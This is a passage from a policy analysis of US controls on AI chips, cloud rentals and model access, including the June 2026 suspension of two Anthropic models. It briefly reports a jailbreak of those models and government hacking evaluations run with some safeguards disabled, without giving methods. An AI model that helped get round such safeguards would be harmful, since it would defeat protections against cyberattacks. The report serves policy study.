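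The exception for recommender systems has a similar weakness, because the exporter's report to BIS may contain only what the customer told the provider. But the exception applies only to § 744.24, so a Chinese company that uses more than half of a data centre to rank videos may still need a licence under BIS's reading of the 2023 control.

### Chinese chips and open-weight models

BIS can object to a foreign buyer's Ascend chips only by arguing that Huawei's suppliers relied on American tools. It has even less legal basis for controlling an open-weight model. The export rules exclude software that its developer has made widely available, an exception described in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. A Chinese developer may also have trained the model without breaking any rule.

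Running such a model takes few chips. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they need 2,800 gigabytes of memory. An H200 has 141 gigabytes, so three eight-chip servers would hold the model. Their combined TPP is about 380,000, or roughly 3 per cent of the threshold in § 744.24.

According to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), British and American government testers compared Kimi K3's hacking ability with that of closed models. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. It finished the attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the best closed models. The testers had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary users would have got less from those models than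 the test suggests. These results are from July, and Moonshot has since released a newer version.

In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption software, but the knowledge spread through academic papers and free software, and by 2000 the government had dropped most of the restrictions. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to open-weight models, which anyone can also copy at almost no cost. The comparison is limited because encryption ran on any computer, while a model with trillions of weights needs expensive chips.

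### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government tried to control access to two finished models by nationality, and for a time nobody could use either. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, had released Mythos 5 to selected users and Fable 5 to the public. Fable had the same underlying abilities as Mythos but more safeguards, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

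On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using the models, inside or outside the United States. The order covered the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It took effect at once. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it switched off both models for every customer.

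The government was worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) covers the two sides' disagreement over how serious it was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, described a method that could make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic said the method had turned up a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. Tech Policy Press mentions another possible reason, that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, but this comes from a single source.

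The government eased the order in stages. On 26 June it allowed Mythos to go to approved organisations, including more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The letter, which Tech Policy Press quotes, also exempted those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. On 30 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, withdrew the controls, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, and access returned the next day. Anthropic agreed to give the government its most advanced models for testing before release.

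Nationality was a poor test for access. An online service may know a customer's email address, payment card and rough location, but none of these establishes citizenship. Even perfect passport checks would have cut off an engineer at a French hospital while letting an American citizen working for a Chinese military contractor keep access.

The letter of 26 June replaced the nationality test with a list of named organisations. That was much easier to apply, because an employer knows who its staff are and has something to lose if it lies. The November rule on computing power is also based on organisations. This kind of test suits chip rental, where a provider may have only a few dozen large customers on long contracts. It would work less well for a service that Anthropic says had reached hundreds of millions of people.

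### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce imposed the June controls through an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence. Just Security notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductors. Anthropic's letter cited a control on military-intelligence users in a few countries, including China and Russia, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country.

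Rozenshtein separates three things the government might have been controlling. The model's weights fit export law best, but they stay on the developer's servers when a customer uses the model online. The model's answers might count as controlled technology if they contained, for example, information necessary to develop software for cyberattacks. The legal argument is weakest for access to the running model.

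The Harvard Law Review essay explains why. In 2016, BIS advised that potential access to a technology does not amount to releasing it. A Fable user sends a question and gets an answer, but never sees the weights or the source code. Treating this exchange as a release would also be hard to reconcile with the older BIS letters on cloud computing.

A company challenged the order in court on 23 June, and the government withdrew it a week later. The November rule also left the question open. It removed the separate classification for the weights of powerful closed models, as Holland & Knight notes, but sending those weights to a party on the Entity List would still need a licence.

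### Distillation

A company can also train its own model by distillation, which means sending a stronger model a very large number of questions and training its own to imitate the answers. The company doesn't need the stronger model's weights, and it may need fewer chips than it would to reach the same ability alone. The Harvard Law Review essay reports that Anthropic has often warned of foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, extracting its models' abilities this way.

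Distillation lets the government argue that giving access to a model is a kind of export, because users can copy some of the model's ability from its answers. But a determined programmer can also partly reconstruct source code from a finished program, and BIS does not treat giving the program to a foreigner in the United States as an export of the source code. The essay therefore doubts that the mere possibility of distillation would persuade a court.

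For now, developers' terms of service are the main limit on distillation. A developer can look for and close accounts that ask unusually many or unusually systematic questions, but a distiller can spread its questions over many accounts or buy access through resellers. Checking who is behind the largest accounts would help more than a general ban, since ordinary users rarely need millions of answers.

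### Matching measures to gaps

Governments have five main measures to choose from, and the table shows where each could help. "No" can also mean that BIS could already act without the measure. For example, BIS could remove the recommender exception by amending its own rule.

| Gap | Remote Access Security Act | Customer checks | Chip location checks | Entity Listing | Joint rules with host countries |
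|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renting inside the United States | Yes | In part | No | No | No |
| Small rentals abroad | In part | In part | No | In part | In part |
| Customers with hidden owners | No | In part | No | In part | In part |
| Recommender systems | No | In part | No | No | In part |
| Chips moved from their declared site | No | In part | Yes | In part | In part |
| Chinese chips and clouds abroad | No | No | No | In part | In part |
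| Open-weight models | No | No | No | No | No |
| American models over the internet | In part | In part | No | No | No |

### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act (RASA) would let BIS control remote access to an item in the same way as its export. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Senate version, S. 3519, has two Republican and two Democratic sponsors. It had not passed by 17 November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*.

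An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. In July, Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) gave RASA a meaningful chance of passing, perhaps as part of the annual defence bill. Time is short because unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. The November rule may also have made the bill seem less urgent to some senators.

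The bill would restrict no one until BIS wrote rules under it specifying the items, countries and customers. But it would give BIS a legal basis for regulating data centres inside the United States, and it would strengthen the agency's position if a foreign provider challenged the November rule in court.

The bill's effect depends on which version becomes law. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from a think tank that studies AI policy, finds the Senate's definition of cloud services too narrow because it includes only infrastructure as a service, meaning plain rental of machines. A restricted company could still train its model on a managed platform, where the provider runs the machines and the customer supplies data and instructions. IAPS recommends adding these platforms to the definition.

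The House text appears broad enough to cover finished software, and therefore access to American AI models. This would give BIS clearer authority than it had in June. It could also give the government power over much ordinary business software, so IAPS advises Congress to set the limits carefully if it takes this approach.

The Senate text may also miss foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. According to IAPS's summary, the bill covers governments, people and companies located in, headquartered in or subject to the jurisdiction of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Hong Kong or Macau. That does not clearly include a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary, which the November rule covers through the ultimate-parent test. If Congress passed the text unchanged, a provider might argue that Congress had authorised less than BIS was already doing.

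### Customer checks

Know-your-customer duties work only if a provider can find a customer's real owners and has a reason to look. In the United States, an executive order of October 2023 directed cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, but the government revoked it in January 2025. Ansari considers such checks technically straightforward for a single provider. But a customer turned away by one company can go to another or divide its work among several.

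Ansari describes a proposal for providers to count the chip-hours each customer uses and raise a warning as the total approaches a limit. Unlike the TPP threshold, this would catch a small cluster that runs for years. It needs no access to the customer's data. But providers would have to share their counts with each other or with a government to catch a customer that uses five providers.

Software can also look for signs of AI training in power use, network traffic and chip activity. Researchers have reached 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model in cooperative conditions, but have not systematically tested the method against customers who try to disguise their work. Even at that accuracy, false alarms can outnumber correct flags when few customers break the rules. Suppose that 10 of a provider's 1,000 customers are training models they should not be, and that the software judges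 each customer correctly 95 per cent of the time. It would flag 9 or 10 of them, along with about 50 innocent customers.

In June two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. The bill is modest, judging by IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). It might help a careful American provider that worries about reporting a customer, but a provider that earns most of its money from one Chinese customer has little reason to report it.

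### Checks on where chips are

A location check uses a chip's response time to estimate the farthest it could be from a trusted server. The server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 500 kilometres. A chip in Johor could answer a server in Singapore in that time. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 38 milliseconds.

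The check needs a key that nobody can copy and a chip that stays connected. A chip that stops responding could be in China, broken or in a warehouse, so an inspector would still have to visit. Even so, regular checks could have narrowed down when Megaspeed's missing chips disappeared. They would not have identified the customers using its other chips, and ByteDance's rented chips in Norway would pass every check.

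Other proposals would have the chip record how much work it does. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but Ansari considers the existing counters the weakest option because they were designed for finding faults and software can access them. A tamper-resistant meter would take up little space. One design uses 10,000 small security blocks of up to 40,000 transistors each, or at most 400 million transistors, half a per cent of an H100's 80 billion. Time is a bigger obstacle than space, since by one estimate the meter would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips. Only American chips and those from companies that agreed to include the meter would have it, so Huawei's probably would not.

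### Entity Listing and joint rules

BIS can add a company to the Entity List quickly and without proving a crime, as it did with Megaspeed. But it has to name the company, and the owners of a listed company can start another. Listing also restricts only the goods a company can receive, so it would not stop a listed Chinese company from renting chips that stay in Texas. The Siasat Daily's *US senators target China tech loopholes* describes one of four bills that Senators Jon Husted and Mark Warner introduced in 2026. The bill would order BIS to review a related problem, whether American affiliates of listed companies can obtain products that their foreign parents cannot, and would at first produce only a report.

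Unlike Washington, a host government such as Malaysia can inspect any building on its territory, require a data centre to identify its customers and apply the same rules to Huawei's chips as to Nvidia's. Apart from the Entity List, a joint system would therefore be the only measure in the table with much chance of reaching Chinese cloud services abroad. It would need a shared definition of a restricted customer and officials with time to enforce it.

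The Western allies ran a system like this during the Cold War through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), which limited technology exports to the Soviet bloc. Its members mostly agreed about the threat. Malaysia, Indonesia and the Gulf states have less reason to agree because they have close business ties with China and earn money from its companies. If one country became strict, customers could move to a neighbour. Washington can offer easier chip licences in return for cooperation, as it did in the Gulf, but without inspections it would be hard to catch a host that took the licences and checked nobody.

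### The case against restricting access

Some people who worry about Chinese AI still oppose cloud controls. Tan's article, which predates the November rule, gives several of their arguments. A few now look weaker, and others look stronger.

US intelligence agencies can watch a Chinese company that rents computing power from an American provider, but they would lose that source if a ban led the company to move to Huawei's cloud. This is a good argument against banning rentals from American companies, including rentals of computers inside the United States. It is much weaker for rentals from a Malaysian or Japanese provider, which American surveillance law does not reach in the same way. Mandatory reporting by American providers might be better than a ban because it would keep the customer where officials can see it.

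Tan argues that Washington could cut off cloud access in a crisis, but only once, so using that option early would waste it. BIS used it on 19 November 2026. Officials can still raise or lower the threshold and grant or refuse licences, so the rule is more adjustable than Tan's argument suggests. But they cannot easily undo its effect on customers' plans. Some customers have already begun moving money to Chinese chips, and relaxing the rule later may not bring all of it back.

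**Retaliation.** China has already answered one American rule, the Affiliates Rule, with controls on rare earths. It also makes 93 per cent of the world's supply of the type of magnet that American weapons need, according to Tan. The usual reply, which seems right, is that any control that matters will provoke a response, so the threat cannot decide the question alone. But a restriction should still add enough security to justify the likely retaliation. Closing the recommender exception, for example, would hurt ByteDance's main business for a rather small gain in security.

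Foreign buyers can easily switch to Chinese AI models, but few can switch to Huawei's chips soon, because Huawei cannot meet demand in China. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that European and Asian customers began looking for less erratic suppliers after the June order, and Chinese open-weight models were available immediately. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* also predicts that countries that fear losing access will turn to Chinese AI. Neither source gives the number of customers who have left.

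The United States controlled GPS and could deny it in a crisis, so Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. Woodward and Rogoyski expect something similar with AI and argue that assurances from Washington will never be fully credible. Rules that name the restricted customers in advance would alarm other countries less than an order that takes effect the same evening.

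**BIS has too few people.** Tan notes that US government auditors have found BIS stretched by hardware controls alone. The agency now also has to handle licences for five more countries, monthly reports, applications from data centres and any disclosures companies make about old deals. One of the bills from Husted and Warner would let it hire up to 25 specialists at a time from outside the civil service. That is a small number, but the work may be more concentrated than it looks, because most of the overseas computing power that Epoch AI tracks at sites with probable Chinese tenants is at three sites in Johor. A few inspectors who knew those sites well could cover a large share of the known rentals, as long as the customers stayed there.
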